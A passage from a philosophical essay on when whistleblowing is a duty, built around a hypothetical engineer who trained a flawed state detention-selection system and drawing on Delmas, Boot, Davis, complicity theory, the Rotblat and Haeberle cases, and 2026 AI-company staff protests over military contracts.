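Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu (2010), in *Risky rescues and the duty to blow the whistle*, argue against making this moral duty a legal one. They sort the rights and duties involved in whistleblowing into two clusters, one concerned with justice and the other with benevolence. Legislators have dealt with justice and now tend to extend rights and duties into benevolence. Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu accept that a positive duty to do good or prevent harm by blowing the whistle may be defensible, but deny that legislating for it is feasible.

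The rescue view suggests why a general law requiring people to speak would work badly. Whether the engineer must speak depends on how much harm she could prevent, how likely she is to succeed and what she would lose. A court would have to reconstruct each of these from what she knew at the time. If it ignored her losses, it would punish people who had no moral duty to speak. If it considered them, few employees could predict whether their silence was a crime. Staff might also avoid opening files to protect themselves, so fewer people would know about the harm.

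Some people do have a legal duty to report wrongdoing, however. Article 40 of France's Code of Criminal Procedure requires officials who learn of a crime through their work to inform the public prosecutor, although there is no criminal penalty for failing to do so. Ethics rules for the US executive branch require employees to disclose waste, fraud, abuse and corruption to the appropriate authorities. Delmas gives the example of doctors and nurses who have to report knife and gunshot wounds, but notes that the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and China have no general legal duty to report corruption.

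Lawmakers can impose these narrower duties because they attach them to particular jobs and name an official recipient for the reports, so nobody has to decide whether an official should have risked prison by calling a journalist. Some of these laws are still unjust. Delmas cites an Alabama immigration law that required public school officials to find out pupils' immigration status and report it to the state. She thinks people plausibly have a moral duty not to make such reports.

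### Reports that may achieve nothing

Even if the engineer had nothing to fear, her duty to expose the detentions would face a difficulty: a report is supposed to help the victims, but officials may ignore it or the public may not care. Her duty to refuse does not face this difficulty, because she fulfills it by refusing to train the system, whether or not the program continues.

DeGeorge's fifth condition deals with this by requiring strong evidence of success, but it seems too strict. If a passer-by has a rope and a one-in-ten chance of reaching a drowning man with it, he must throw the rope, since he loses nothing by trying. The chance of success should affect how much someone must give up to make the attempt, not whether he has any duty to make it.

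One way to do this is to multiply the harm by the chance of preventing it. If a report would succeed with probability *p*, the most she must lose by making it is *R*(*p* × *h*) instead of *R*(*h*). In the earlier illustration, a year of the engineer's liberty weighs as much as ten years of other people's. If the program would wrongly hold two hundred people for a year each and her report were certain to stop it, she would have to accept up to twenty years in prison. If the report had a one-in-twenty chance of stopping it, it would prevent ten years of detention on average, and she would have to accept up to one year.

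Delmas argues that telling the public about a wrong is valuable even if the whistleblower expects the wrong to continue, because informed citizens make better collective decisions and have something like a right to know what their government does. A report to the authorities, by contrast, is meant to make them stop the wrong, so it is worth little if they do nothing.

This gives the engineer a reason to speak even when she has no hope for the current detainees, though a weaker one than the prospect of freeing them. It might be worth risking her job so that voters learn what their government is doing, but accepting ten years in prison for that purpose alone looks supererogatory. A disclosure that fails now may also make a later one more credible, and a fair estimate of *p* × *h* would include that chance.

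Reporting wrongdoing to people who will not act on it can also be unreasonable. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, discuss an employee who reports corruption to an internal committee that lacks independence or whose members are corrupt. If she knows the odds, she takes an unreasonable risk of retaliation. Her motive is noble, but her act is one "of mere testimony". So the engineer does not have to report to an inspector who will only pass her name to the minister.

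### Whether releasing secrets is itself a wrong

Giving the system's documents to a journalist usually breaks a promise of secrecy, whereas refusing to work on the system does not. Several philosophers think breaking that promise makes leaking presumptively wrong, meaning that there is always a serious moral reason against it, although stronger reasons can sometimes override that one. If they are right, it is harder to establish a duty to leak than a duty to refuse, even when leaking poses no risk to the leaker.

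Boot (2018), in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, gives three grounds for the presumption. Civil servants often swear to keep classified information secret, their role carries its own duties, and citizens should respect the way a democracy has allocated power, including the power to decide what is secret. One objection is that a promise cannot bind anyone to do evil. Lady Macbeth's talk of swearing to kill a child, for example, creates no obligation to kill one. Boot answers that a promise to protect documents is not a promise to do something immoral, at least in a state that is nearly just. The engineer can reply that keeping this particular secret helps the detentions continue, which is a reason to think her promise is outweighed.

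Boot accepts that some leaks are justified but denies that anyone has a right to leak. A right normally lets people act as they choose without first proving that their choice benefits the public. When the European Court of Human Rights decides whether freedom of expression protects a leaker, it weighs the public's interest in the information against the harm to the authority. The leaker's own right does not affect that comparison. Boot therefore thinks the law should not excuse anyone in advance but should let justified leakers defend themselves in court.

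Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, also accepts the presumption, but she rejects most explanations of it. Promises can be outweighed. Edward Snowden, who gave journalists documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, had also sworn to defend the Constitution, not to keep secrets. Disloyalty cannot explain the presumption either, because some people leak out of concern for their country. Harm does not explain it in every case. Officials warned that publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, would endanger troops, but no evidence supported this. A leaker can also remove dangerous details.

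Delmas's own explanation is that leaking is "political vigilantism". The leaker crosses a boundary that a legitimate state has drawn around its secrets, to challenge how the state uses its power. Spies cross the same boundary, but they want to weaken the state's ability to protect itself. Delmas thinks political vigilantism can be justified when the state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker should normally try lawful routes first, unless they would be useless, and should take care to limit the harm.

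This explanation depends on whether the state is democratic. After the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, the Chinese government failed to record the casualties, so the artist Ai Weiwei compiled a list of the children who had died and published it on his blog. Police later beat him. Delmas thinks that he took a great risk but did nothing presumptively wrong, because an undemocratic state has little or no claim to have its boundaries respected. If the engineer's government were a dictatorship, only her own losses and the harm a leak might do to others would count against leaking.

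The political theorist Rahul Sagar is more sceptical of leaks. In *Should We Rely on Whistleblowers?*, he allows an official to disclose classified information if it clearly reveals wrongdoing and an immediate, serious threat to the public interest, and if she tries in good faith to limit the damage. She must also identify herself, so that the public can judge whether her view of the wrong is disinterested. Kumar and Santoro distinguish three arguments in his work and reply to each.

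His first argument, about accountability, is that nobody elected or appointed the leaker to decide what the public should know. Kumar and Santoro reply that she does not decide for the public, because she gives citizens evidence and lets them judge it. This reply is convincing when the secret is a crime, but less convincing when publication itself does the damage, because citizens can then no longer choose to keep the secret.

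Sagar also argues that governments need loyalty and trust to function, and that leaks can expose sources and make it harder to recruit informers. Kumar and Santoro accept that some leaks are malicious or harmful, but not that all are. They want congressional committees or similar bodies to test national security claims instead of treating them as final.

The last argument is that the leaker may not know why the officials acted as they did, or what might follow if their secret became public. This worry applies to the engineer, who has seen the error rate but may not know of a rule requiring a judge to review each name before an arrest. Kumar and Santoro reply that everyone acts on imperfect information, so Sagar's standard would rule out every leak. They ask for true, well-documented evidence of a crime or a gross violation of rights. The engineer could meet that standard for her test results,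 but she would need further evidence to claim that innocent people will go to prison because of the errors.

Sagar demands that leakers identify themselves, though he recognises that officials have little reason to do so, because managers and colleagues can then retaliate. If only identified leakers act permissibly, the only permissible leak is the most dangerous kind, and the danger will release nearly everyone from any duty to make it. Kumar and Santoro think an anonymous disclosure is better than silence when the evidence is good, the matter is of public interest and the law does not protect whistleblowers. If they are right, a leaker is permitted to lower her own risk by staying anonymous, and the duty will bind more often.

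Others deny that whistleblowing starts out under suspicion. Bocchiola and Ceva (2021), in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, point out that writers usually justify it as a last resort, with arguments borrowed from civil disobedience. They argue that it can instead be an ordinary practice, because officeholders share responsibility for examining and correcting their institution. Ceva and Bocchiola, in *Is whistleblowing a duty?*, conclude that whistleblowing is a duty when it is part of an organisation's system of accountability, but may only be praiseworthy when it is an act of individual dissent.

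This argument is strongest for reports to a manager, an inspector or a legislative committee. Running a program properly plausibly includes reporting its errors, but it's harder to see how holding an office could include a duty to give secret papers to someone the institution has not cleared. Bellaby offers an argument that does cover disclosures to the press. He argues that the state has authority over its secrets because it represents the political community, and that when its intelligence service becomes a threat to that community, this authority passes to the insider who can see what is happening. His argument also requires that the official checks have failed, since otherwise any employee who disagreed with a policy could claim the same authority.

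A leak can be justified whether the duty of secrecy is outweighed or lapses, but the leaker has to give up more if it lapses. Suppose that a leak would spare innocent people sixty years of detention on average, and that the breach of secrecy is as serious as forty years of detention. If the duty of secrecy still counts, only twenty years are left to weigh against the engineer's own loss. At a ratio of ten to one, she would have to accept up to two years in prison. If the duty lapses when a state hides a grave crime, all sixty years count and the limit is six.

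### Choosing a channel

Under DeGeorge's conditions, a whistleblower goes first to the immediate superior, then up to the board, and only then to the public. Bellaby prefers to match the audience to the wrong, but warns whistleblowers not to jump to a wider audience because it is easier. He thinks Snowden was right to go to the press, because a secret court, a congressional committee and the president had all approved the surveillance in some form, so complaining to them would have meant complaining to people who already agreed with it. If a few officers had misused a lawful program, an internal report would have been the right choice, because publishing the agency's methods would have done more harm than it prevented.

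Reporting to an authorised recipient helps with Sagar's worry about missing context. An inspector with clearance can find out whether a judge reviews the names, so the engineer doesn't have to know everything before she reports to him. She should know a good deal more before she publishes. The presumption against releasing secrets also doesn't apply to her report, because a cleared recipient may see the documents.

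An internal report can make every later step more dangerous for a researcher, since her managers will know who objected if a story then appears in the press. Using approved channels did not protect Thomas Drake, an NSA official. As Delmas recounts, he complained about domestic surveillance to his superiors, to two inspectors general and to the intelligence committees of Congress. Years later, he gave unclassified documents to a newspaper. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, dropped those charges just before the trial and accepted a guilty plea to a misdemeanour. Three colleagues who also used lawful means faced harassment. Snowden could cite their treatment as a reason for not trying to go through his superiors.

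Suppose the engineer has three channels and the two hundred innocent people are still at risk of a year's detention each. Her expected loss in each case is everything she stands to lose, adjusted for risk and converted into time in prison. The table leaves out any wrong done by releasing secrets.

| Channel | Chance of stopping the detentions | Most she must lose | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
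| Agency inspector | 2% | About five months | Six months | She may report but need not |
| Oversight committee, in confidence | 10% | Two years | Three months | She must report |
| Journalist | 30% | Six years | Eight years | Cost releases her |

Going to a journalist would give the engineer the best chance of stopping the detentions, but she has no duty to do it. She does have a duty to go to the committee, although this will probably fail, because she would lose so little by going. DeGeorge's fifth condition would release her from any duty to use any of the three options, since none is likely to succeed. That is hard to accept for the committee, because she would be giving up three months of her liberty for a one-in-ten chance of saving two hundred people from a year's detention.

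These results depend on how risky each channel is. If the committee leaks names and her expected loss there rises to three years, she no longer has a duty to approach it. If she could reach the journalist anonymously and expected to lose four years instead of eight, that loss alone would no longer release her. Her duty to leak would then depend on whether she may do so while the committee is still available, and on how much weight the breach of secrecy has. If that breach counts as forty years of detention, the most she must be willing to lose is two years, so the expected loss of four years releases her again.

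Anonymous reporting has worked elsewhere. "Deep Throat", who helped the *Washington Post* report the Watergate scandal, stayed anonymous for decades. Delmas also describes RosPil, a website set up by the Russian activist Alexei Navalny, which let people submit evidence of corruption anonymously. After it opened, the authorities cancelled government contracts worth millions of dollars. Anonymity would protect the engineer less if only five people had seen her test results.

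Protecting whistleblowers reduces what they risk by reporting. For Delmas, it is also a reliable sign that the authorities want to stop wrongdoing, so a report is more likely to succeed. An agency that lets staff report confidentially to an independent inspector removes their best reason for silence. Even if rescuers need to give up very little, staff must then report a grave wrong, because a report that takes an afternoon and carries almost no risk falls within any plausible limit on what they must sacrifice. An engineer who could report this way but stays silent cannot defend herself by pointing to what happened to Morris or Drake, since she would not face the same consequences.

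## Exposing wrongdoing as a duty that comes from having taken part

The rescue view fits a colleague who finds the engineer's test results by chance better than it fits the engineer, because she trained the system. A passer-by at the pond owes the child some help, but a man who knocked the child in owes much more. If the engineer is more like that man, she may be obliged to give up nearly as much to speak out as to refuse the work. The asymmetry would then fail for many of the people best placed to know what a secret program is doing.

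### Davis's paradoxes and Kline's reply

Davis uses "paradox" to mean a clash between the standard view and the facts about whistleblowing. He found so many exceptions that they "seem to swamp the rule". His test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the January 1986 launch, Boisjoly argued that the cold could make the rockets' rubber seals fail. Managers overruled him, the shuttle broke apart, and all seven people on board died. Boisjoly later testified before the presidential commission that investigated the disaster.

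One of the three paradoxes Davis describes is the paradox of burden. Under the standard view, speaking out is help for strangers, which people owe when it does not require too much of them, but whistleblowers usually lose a great deal. In one survey that *Whistle-blowing and morality* cites, two thirds of whistleblowers had severe financial problems, and a whistleblower in another study put his legal costs at more than $130,000. Under the standard view, most of these people would have had no duty to speak, though many of them felt they did.

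The paradox of missing harm is that the standard view requires the report to prevent a serious harm, but many whistleblowers reveal wrongs that injure nobody or are already over. Boisjoly, for example, testified after the astronauts had died. The paradox of failure is that the standard view requires good reason to think that speaking out will work, but it often fails.

In *On complicity theory*, Kline (2006) defends the standard view by arguing that the paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of it, or on misreadings of well-known cases such as Challenger and the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. A defender could argue that although Boisjoly could not save the seven astronauts, his testimony could protect later crews, because NASA meant to fly the shuttle again. They could add that fraud harms the people who pay for it, and that a report that fails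 may still have been worth making, given its chance of success.

The paradox of burden is harder to answer. A defender can say that whistleblowers who ruin themselves do more than they have to, and that their feeling of having no choice proves little, since people who run into burning houses often say the same. *Whistle-blowing and morality* also suggests that selling your house and cars and sending the money to starving people would save more lives than any whistleblower has saved. Hardly anyone does this, so people who call whistleblowing a duty even at great personal sacrifice are setting others a rule they do not follow themselves. But the comparison works only if the whistleblower is a bystander. A whistleblower who took part in the wrongdoing is more like someone who stole the starving people's food, and who could not justify keeping his house by pointing out that nobody else sells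 theirs.

### Speaking out to avoid complicity

Davis thinks that whistleblowers are usually deeply involved in what they reveal. Their obligation should therefore "derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", in the words that Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes. Kenyon, in *Repercussions and responsibility*, paraphrases his theory as six conditions. A person must blow the whistle when:

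1. She knows about the wrong because of her involvement in the organisation responsible for it.
2. She is a voluntary member of that organisation.
3. She believes that what it is doing is morally wrong.
4. She believes that her own involvement contributes to the wrong, and that the wrong will probably continue unless she reports it.
5. She has good reason for both of those beliefs.
6. Both beliefs are true.

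None of these conditions requires that anyone be harmed or that the report succeed, so the paradoxes of missing harm and failure no longer arise. The burden is also easier to explain, because a duty not to take part in wrongdoing can require heavy losses. The second condition excludes conscripts, and the sixth means that an honest mistake about what the organisation is doing creates no duty. The engineer meets all six conditions if she joined the program freely.

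The fourth condition does not fit some cases well. Boisjoly testified after the launch, when he could no longer contribute to it. The theory covers him only if some other wrong was continuing, such as a misleading account of the disaster that his silence would have helped his employer give.

A more serious difficulty is that people can often end their part in a wrong by resigning, without exposing it. A translator who interprets at unlawful interrogations can refuse to attend the next one. Davis's theory is most convincing when stopping work is not enough because what someone has already done will go on contributing to the wrong, as in the engineer's case.

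Kline mainly objects that complicity theory cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even though a disclosure can damage a company's reputation, its shareholders and its workers' jobs. If the point of speaking out were to avoid being complicit, it would be hard to see why other people should bear that damage. A cleaner who loses her job when the detention program closes could ask why the engineer's conscience matters more than her wages. A good answer has to mention the people who would otherwise be locked up, so preventing harm must be part of what justifies speaking out. Complicity can still help to settle who has to speak out and how much they must be ready to lose.

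None of complicity theory's six conditions concerns what the whistleblower would lose. Read literally, they would require a man who maintains the program's computers to expose it even if he would go to prison, although his contribution is remote. More plausibly, how much someone must sacrifice to expose wrongdoing depends on how much they contributed to it, as it does for refusing to take part.

Kenyon objects that neither theory accounts for retaliation being much worse for some people than for others. She proposes a sliding scale on which people with more privilege, in society and at work, have a stronger duty to speak. The limit on how much a bystander must sacrifice already implies this, because a director with savings and allies loses less by reporting than a junior engineer on a temporary visa. Among contributors, another reason to expect more of the director is that they have usually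 contributed more to the wrongdoing.

### What officials owe after government wrongdoing

If you break a neighbour's window, you owe them a new one. Boot argues that civil servants who are complicit in government wrongdoing likewise owe a remedy, and are to blame if they fail to provide it. Sometimes the most effective remedy is to tell the public.

Disclosure is not always the right remedy. For many years, Dutch officials wrongly demanded that families pay back childcare benefits, in some cases on discriminatory grounds. An official who had sent out the demands could have corrected the files she handled, objected to her superiors or helped families to appeal. Boot's conditions for a justified leak, including that it be a last resort, still apply when the leak is a remedy, so an official who can put things right without leaking has to do so. The engineer might persuade her managers to withdraw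 the system, or repair it before anyone uses it. If she succeeds, she has remedied her own part and no longer has a duty to disclose on that ground, though she may still have a rescuer's duty if officials go on detaining innocent people by other means.

Stronger reasons, such as avoiding harm to other people or to the public interest, can override the duty to provide a remedy. Boot is less definite about losses to the official herself. He asks whether they make whistleblowing more than duty requires, but he also holds that agencies ought to let staff dissent meaningfully without suffering for it, and that states could pass comprehensive protection laws. Officials would then lose less by speaking out, so fewer could claim that it is too much to ask.

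Legal protection for whistleblowers is still patchy. According to Oxford Political Review's *Breaking Ranks* (2026), fewer than one in twenty claims under Britain's main whistleblowing law succeed, and about four in five Australian public servants who blow the whistle report harassment, dismissal or disciplinary action. In 2019 Boot knew of no country that gave people who leaked classified documents to the media a right to protection from retaliation. The legal defence he proposes would fail if the leak did not serve the public interest, and would probably only reduce the sentence of someone who leaked too early or too carelessly.

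Boot writes about civil servants, but many people who handle state secrets work for private companies, as Edward Snowden did when he worked for a contractor. If the duty to provide a remedy comes from contributing to the wrong rather than from holding public office, it applies as much to a company engineer who trains a system for the state as to the official who commissions it.

Bocchiola and Ceva trace the duty to membership of an institution, and they hold that an institution's own members are primarily responsible for overseeing it. On this view, a colleague who finds the engineer's test results by chance also has a duty to report them, even though he did none of the work.

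Emanuela Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti later applied a similar idea to corruption, which they understand as a breach of officeholders' duty to answer for how they use their powers. Santoro (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption*, objects that disclosures should be a last resort rather than a common way of making colleagues answerable, and that the account does not distinguish adequately between degrees of involvement.

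A person's involvement in wrongdoing affects how much she must be willing to lose to expose it. A clerk and a director are equally members of the agency, so membership can explain why both should report errors through normal channels, but not why the director should have to risk more. A duty that simply comes with a job seems to require only fairly small sacrifices, such as extra work, awkward meetings and perhaps a poor appraisal. Any argument that someone must risk prison has to be based on the size of the harm or her part in it.

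### The poisoned teapot

Philosophers have tried to isolate the effect of someone's own part by imagining a person who has finished a harmful act but whose victim has not yet been harmed. Suppose a man puts poison in a teapot. The woman who will drink from it comes home in an hour, and he can still phone to warn her. If he doesn't and she dies, he has certainly killed her by poisoning the tea, but it is less clear how to classify his decision not to phone.

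Ingmar Persson used such a case to argue that the doctrine of doing and allowing contradicts itself. Since keeping quiet only allows the woman to die, a heavy enough loss would make it permissible. But keeping quiet also makes the man her killer, which the same loss would not justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* answers that most defenders of the doctrine contrast doing harm with merely allowing it. They can say that being permitted to let someone die does not mean being permitted to let your own poison kill her. Persson anticipated this answer and raised further objections to it.

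Defenders then have to explain why the poisoner's past makes such a difference. Jason Hanna argued in 2014 that their explanations prove too much, because the reasons for thinking his silence worse than a bystander's also seem to show that it is as bad as doing the harm. If defenders give reasons for thinking it is not that bad, those reasons seem to imply that it is no worse than a bystander's silence.

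Both extremes are hard to accept. If the poisoner's silence merely allows harm, the lower limit *R*(*h*) applies. A passer-by probably would not have to lose both legs to save the woman, so the poisoner would not have to either. But if his silence is as bad as poisoning her, he may have to let other people die. On his way to the phone, for example, he might pass a burning house with five people inside whom only he can rescue. If he rescues them, he will be too late to warn the woman. Most people think one may not poison somebody to save five others, so he would have to leave the five to burn.

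The poisoner created the danger, so it is fairer for the loss to fall on him than on the woman. If a neighbour could save her only by breaking the poisoner's leg, most people would let the neighbour do it, and the poisoner can hardly object if he is morally required to accept the same injury. This puts the limit on what he must lose himself close to *D*(*h*). But the five people in the house had nothing to do with the poison, and fairness gives no reason to put any of the loss on them. Hanna could still ask why such a strong duty to warn gives way to the needs of strangers, but a reason to put losses on the person who created a danger does not also justify putting them on other people.

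Some of the poisoner's losses do not count at all against his duty to phone. If he phones, the police may learn what he did and he may go to prison. He has no claim to escape a fair punishment, so he cannot cite it as a reason to let the woman die. Likewise, an engineer who had knowingly falsified test results could not cite a fair penalty for the falsification as a reason to stay silent. An unjust sentence for revealing a grave wrong would still count.

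Now suppose the poisoner is a waiter who took the powder from a jar marked "sugar" and has just discovered the mistake. He is not to blame, but the woman would be safe if he had stayed at home. In Barry's terms, he therefore gives rise to the cost, while a customer who overhears the news does not. The waiter seems to owe her more than the customer does. It is much less clear that he would have to lose his legs for her, because the mix-up is bad luck for both of them. A limit somewhere between *R*(*h*) and *D*(*h*) seems right for him.

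### A finished system in other people's hands

The engineer is closer to the waiter than to the murderer if she finished her training work before she saw the test results. But she was only partly ignorant, because she knew that the system would choose people for detention, and any such system makes some mistakes. She would be much closer to the waiter if her managers had told her that the software would sort visa applications. If she had avoided the test results because she suspected what they contained, she should have to bear as much as someone who knew.

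The compensation ratings that Barry and colleagues collected suggest that people who enable harm innocently owe little more than bystanders do. By that standard, an engineer who unknowingly enabled the detentions might owe no more than any colleague. But the innocent man in their stories did not know about the danger while he could still prevent the injury, whereas the engineer has learned about it in time to speak out.

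The earlier illustration, in which ten people are wrongly detained for a year each, can show how much the limit depends on her part in the harm. There, the limit was a tenth of the harm for a bystander and ten times the harm for someone who does it. Suppose, as a midpoint, that the limit for someone who contributed in ignorance equals the harm.

| Who could report it | Most she must serve if a report is certain to work | Most she must serve if it has a one-in-ten chance |
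|---|---|---|
| A colleague who found the results by chance | One year | About five weeks |
| An engineer who trained the system in ignorance | Ten years | One year |
| An engineer who trained it knowing the results, if her silence counts as doing harm | The rest of her life | Ten years |

Under these assumptions, people who have taken part in wrongdoing can be required to give up much more to expose it than people who have not. If a report is certain to work, the engineer who knew must give up as much to expose the harm as she would to avoid doing it. If the report has only a one-in-ten chance of undoing the harm, she must give up at most ten years to make it, though she must still give up the rest of her life rather than do the harm. Real reports are seldom certain to work, so the duty to abstain can still require more than the duty to expose for people who have taken part, but the difference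 is smaller.

The teapot case differs from the engineer's in other ways. The poisoner can warn the victim, who will then leave the tea alone. The engineer's managers already know about the errors and are going ahead, so she has to find someone who can overrule them. She has still contributed, but if their decision makes her only an enabler, her limit should be lower than the poisoner's.

The researcher is one of many contributors. If twenty people trained the system and one of them gives the oversight committee convincing evidence, the other nineteen no longer have to send the same evidence, though they may have to confirm it. If nobody has reported the wrongdoing, each of the twenty still has a duty to report it.

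The poisoner's phone call endangers nobody, but publishing the engineer's documents could reveal the name of an informer inside a violent gang. She would then be putting him in danger to repair harm she caused. Like the people in the burning house, he should not have to suffer for that. Her duty to repair the harm means she must be willing to lose more, but it does not reduce the protection that other people are owed.

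Her responsibility also changes with what happens to the system. If her successors replace it with a new one trained using none of her work, the detentions no longer depend on anything she did, and her limit falls back towards a bystander's. If they copy it into a second program, she owes more people a warning. The Ford Pinto shows that a warning can be useful long after the design is finished. According to Minnesota State's *Confidentiality and its limits*, Ford's engineers told executives about the fuel tank before production began, and the company sold the car from 1971 without fixing it. A still-unidentified insider leaked documents to the press in 1977. Ford recalled the car the following year, when many of the Pintos it had sold were still on the road.

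The poisoner can still tell the woman's doctors what he used after she has drunk the tea. Similarly, the engineer's evidence could still shorten the detention of people already in prison, since it continues for as long as nobody corrects the mistake.

### Whether leaving ends the duty

Resigning seems to release the engineer from Davis's duty, which binds only members. A duty that comes with an office should likewise end when she leaves the office, except perhaps for reports she failed to make while she held it. A remedial duty survives resignation, just as the poisoner must still warn the woman after he walks out of the kitchen.

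Once she leaves, she no longer has a job to lose, so a report that was too risky before may become a duty. But she can no longer get new evidence, and secrecy laws may still apply to her. Boot quotes a legal guide according to which Britain's Official Secrets Act gives even former members of the security services no right to make a general disclosure, including as a last resort against grave wrongdoing.

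Ronald Haeberle was an army photographer at My Lai, the Vietnamese village where American soldiers killed more than 500 civilians in March 1968. He returned to civilian life less than two weeks later, with photographs of the dead. He released them only in November 1969, after newspapers had reported the massacre. When asked why he had waited, he said the army had trained him to suppress anything unflattering to it. Many people think he had a duty to come forward sooner, because his evidence was so strong and releasing it earlier might have saved other civilians. The Minnesota State textbook also gives the opposing argument, that he was not a professional with a special duty to the public and so did more than morality required.

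That second argument puts too much weight on professional status. The textbook itself says that a professional whose work contributes to harm has a duty to speak, and shares more of the guilt by staying silent. The same seems true of a photographer or a lorry driver whose work contributes as much. The better argument for Haeberle is that taking photographs did not help to kill anyone, which would leave him with only a bystander's duty. Even so, a bystander with his evidence could have a strong duty to speak once he had left the army and no longer risked his place in it.

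The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb project, then left and kept quiet. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay about leaving, he writes that he worked on the bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat was shocked, but stayed. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb, so he no longer had a reason to be at the Los Alamos laboratory, and he asked to go back to Britain.

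Rotblat told his superior, the British physicist James Chadwick, that he was leaving. Chadwick then learned from the laboratory's intelligence chief that agents had compiled a thick dossier on Rotblat, in which they alleged that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Most of it was invention, and Rotblat could refute the reported conversations because the agents had dated them. But he had met someone in nearby Santa Fe, which broke a security rule and left him vulnerable, even though Chadwick had allowed the meetings and they had nothing to do with the project. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

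Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared from a train on the way, and he never got it back. According to a summary of a later interview on the archive site Digital Commonwealth, the American authorities nearly blocked his departure. Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

Going to the press would have told Germany and Japan about the bomb in the middle of the war, and a remedial duty could not have required that of Rotblat. Telling his colleagues was a more realistic option, since they already knew the secret. Many of them, like him, had joined because of Germany. When Rotblat asked why they stayed, the most common answer was that they wanted to see whether the theory was right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project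 should have stopped but feared for their careers.

Rotblat's reasons alone might have changed few minds, as the Palermo experiment suggests. If he had talked, the officials who held the dossier could have used it against him. The small chance of success and the serious risk of prison probably released him from any duty to defy the order, even though he had worked on the bomb. After the war, the risk was smaller and the bomb's existence was public. He then helped to set up an association of atomic scientists and a travelling exhibition about nuclear energy, and was involved in founding the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. He also moved his research into medicine. Boot's idea of a remedy can cover work like this, which doesn't require leaking secrets.

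### When silence becomes concealment

If Rotblat had left without any explanation, his colleagues might have guessed that a physicist who walked out just as Germany ceased to be a threat had moral doubts. The cover story about his wife gave them a reason to stop guessing. He may well have been worried about her, but even a true statement can mislead people about why someone is leaving. Still, he had to agree to the story in order to leave, and that was plainly better than staying to work on a bomb he no longer thought justified.

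Some philosophers think that silence alone can make a person complicit. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* gives the example of someone who knows that a colleague is sexually harassing his students, is obliged to report it, and becomes complicit by saying nothing. This seems right when reporting is safe. But on this account the silence is complicit because the person was already obliged to speak, so we cannot use complicity to work out how much the person must sacrifice to meet that obligation. If the prospect of ten years in prison releases the engineer's colleague from the duty to report, his silence is not a failure and does not make him a party to the detentions.

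Making a false statement, unlike staying silent, is an act. Suppose the engineer's managers ask her to sign a false certificate that the system has passed its accuracy tests. If officials need the certificate to start using the system, signing it is another contribution to the detentions, so the higher limit for abstaining applies. She might be permitted to stay silent to keep her career, but still be required to refuse to sign even if refusing ends it.

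The same goes for denying the facts. If the oversight committee asks whether the system makes serious errors and she answers that she is not free to discuss it, she is still keeping silent, and her answer may even prompt the committee to look further. If she answers no, she may end an inquiry that would have protected the people on the list, which makes her like Sue taking away the rock. Someone who once assured the committee in good faith that the system was accurate falls between these cases. She has not lied, but the committee is still relying on her word, so she has a stronger duty to correct it than a colleague who never gave any assurance.

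An employer that withholds severance pay until the engineer signs a promise of silence, or a non-disparagement agreement of the kind some AI companies have used, is threatening to take what she is already owed, and that loss counts in deciding whether she is released from the duty to speak. Extra money for her silence is like pay for wrongful work, so having to give it up cannot release her. If she keeps quiet because she fears prison, she can speak once the threat has passed, but a contract is meant to keep her quiet even then. Boot's point that a promise to protect documents is not a promise to do wrong does not apply here, because she would be promising to hide a particular wrong she already knows about. The promise probably would not bind her, and if she broke it, she could not count having to repay the extra money among her losses.

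## What staff of national AI programs must bear

The earlier illustrations used invented penalties. Real penalties depend on the country, the employer and whether the person reveals secrets. Governments and companies changed several of them in 2026.

### Refusing and resigning

In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned after the company agreed to make its AI systems available inside secure US Defense Department computers. NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports her objection that OpenAI announced the agreement before it had properly defined the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. She wrote that those limits "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

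Kalinowski left OpenAI and said why without revealing secrets. She gave up a job and a team she cared about, but she planned to take some time off and keep building robots elsewhere, and NPR mentions no lawsuit, threat or blacklisting. She worked on robots and hardware, so she was further from the Pentagon's systems than a colleague who adapts OpenAI's models to run on them. If the military's use of the models turned out to be gravely wrong, that colleague would have had the stronger duty to leave.

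The following month, nearly 600 Google employees signed an open letter against letting the US military use the company's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google signed the deal anyway and told staff it "proudly" works with the military. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures. In 2018, by contrast, thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned, which led Google to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI.

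Nolan does not report that Google punished any signer, but her article appeared within days of the deal. One researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, would speak to her only anonymously, while another, Alex Turner, called the deal "shameful" under his own name. In April 2024 Google fired 28 employees after more disruptive protests, sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Signing a letter is a mild way of exposing wrongdoing, but a signer who goes back to improving Gemini for the same customers has not refused to take part.

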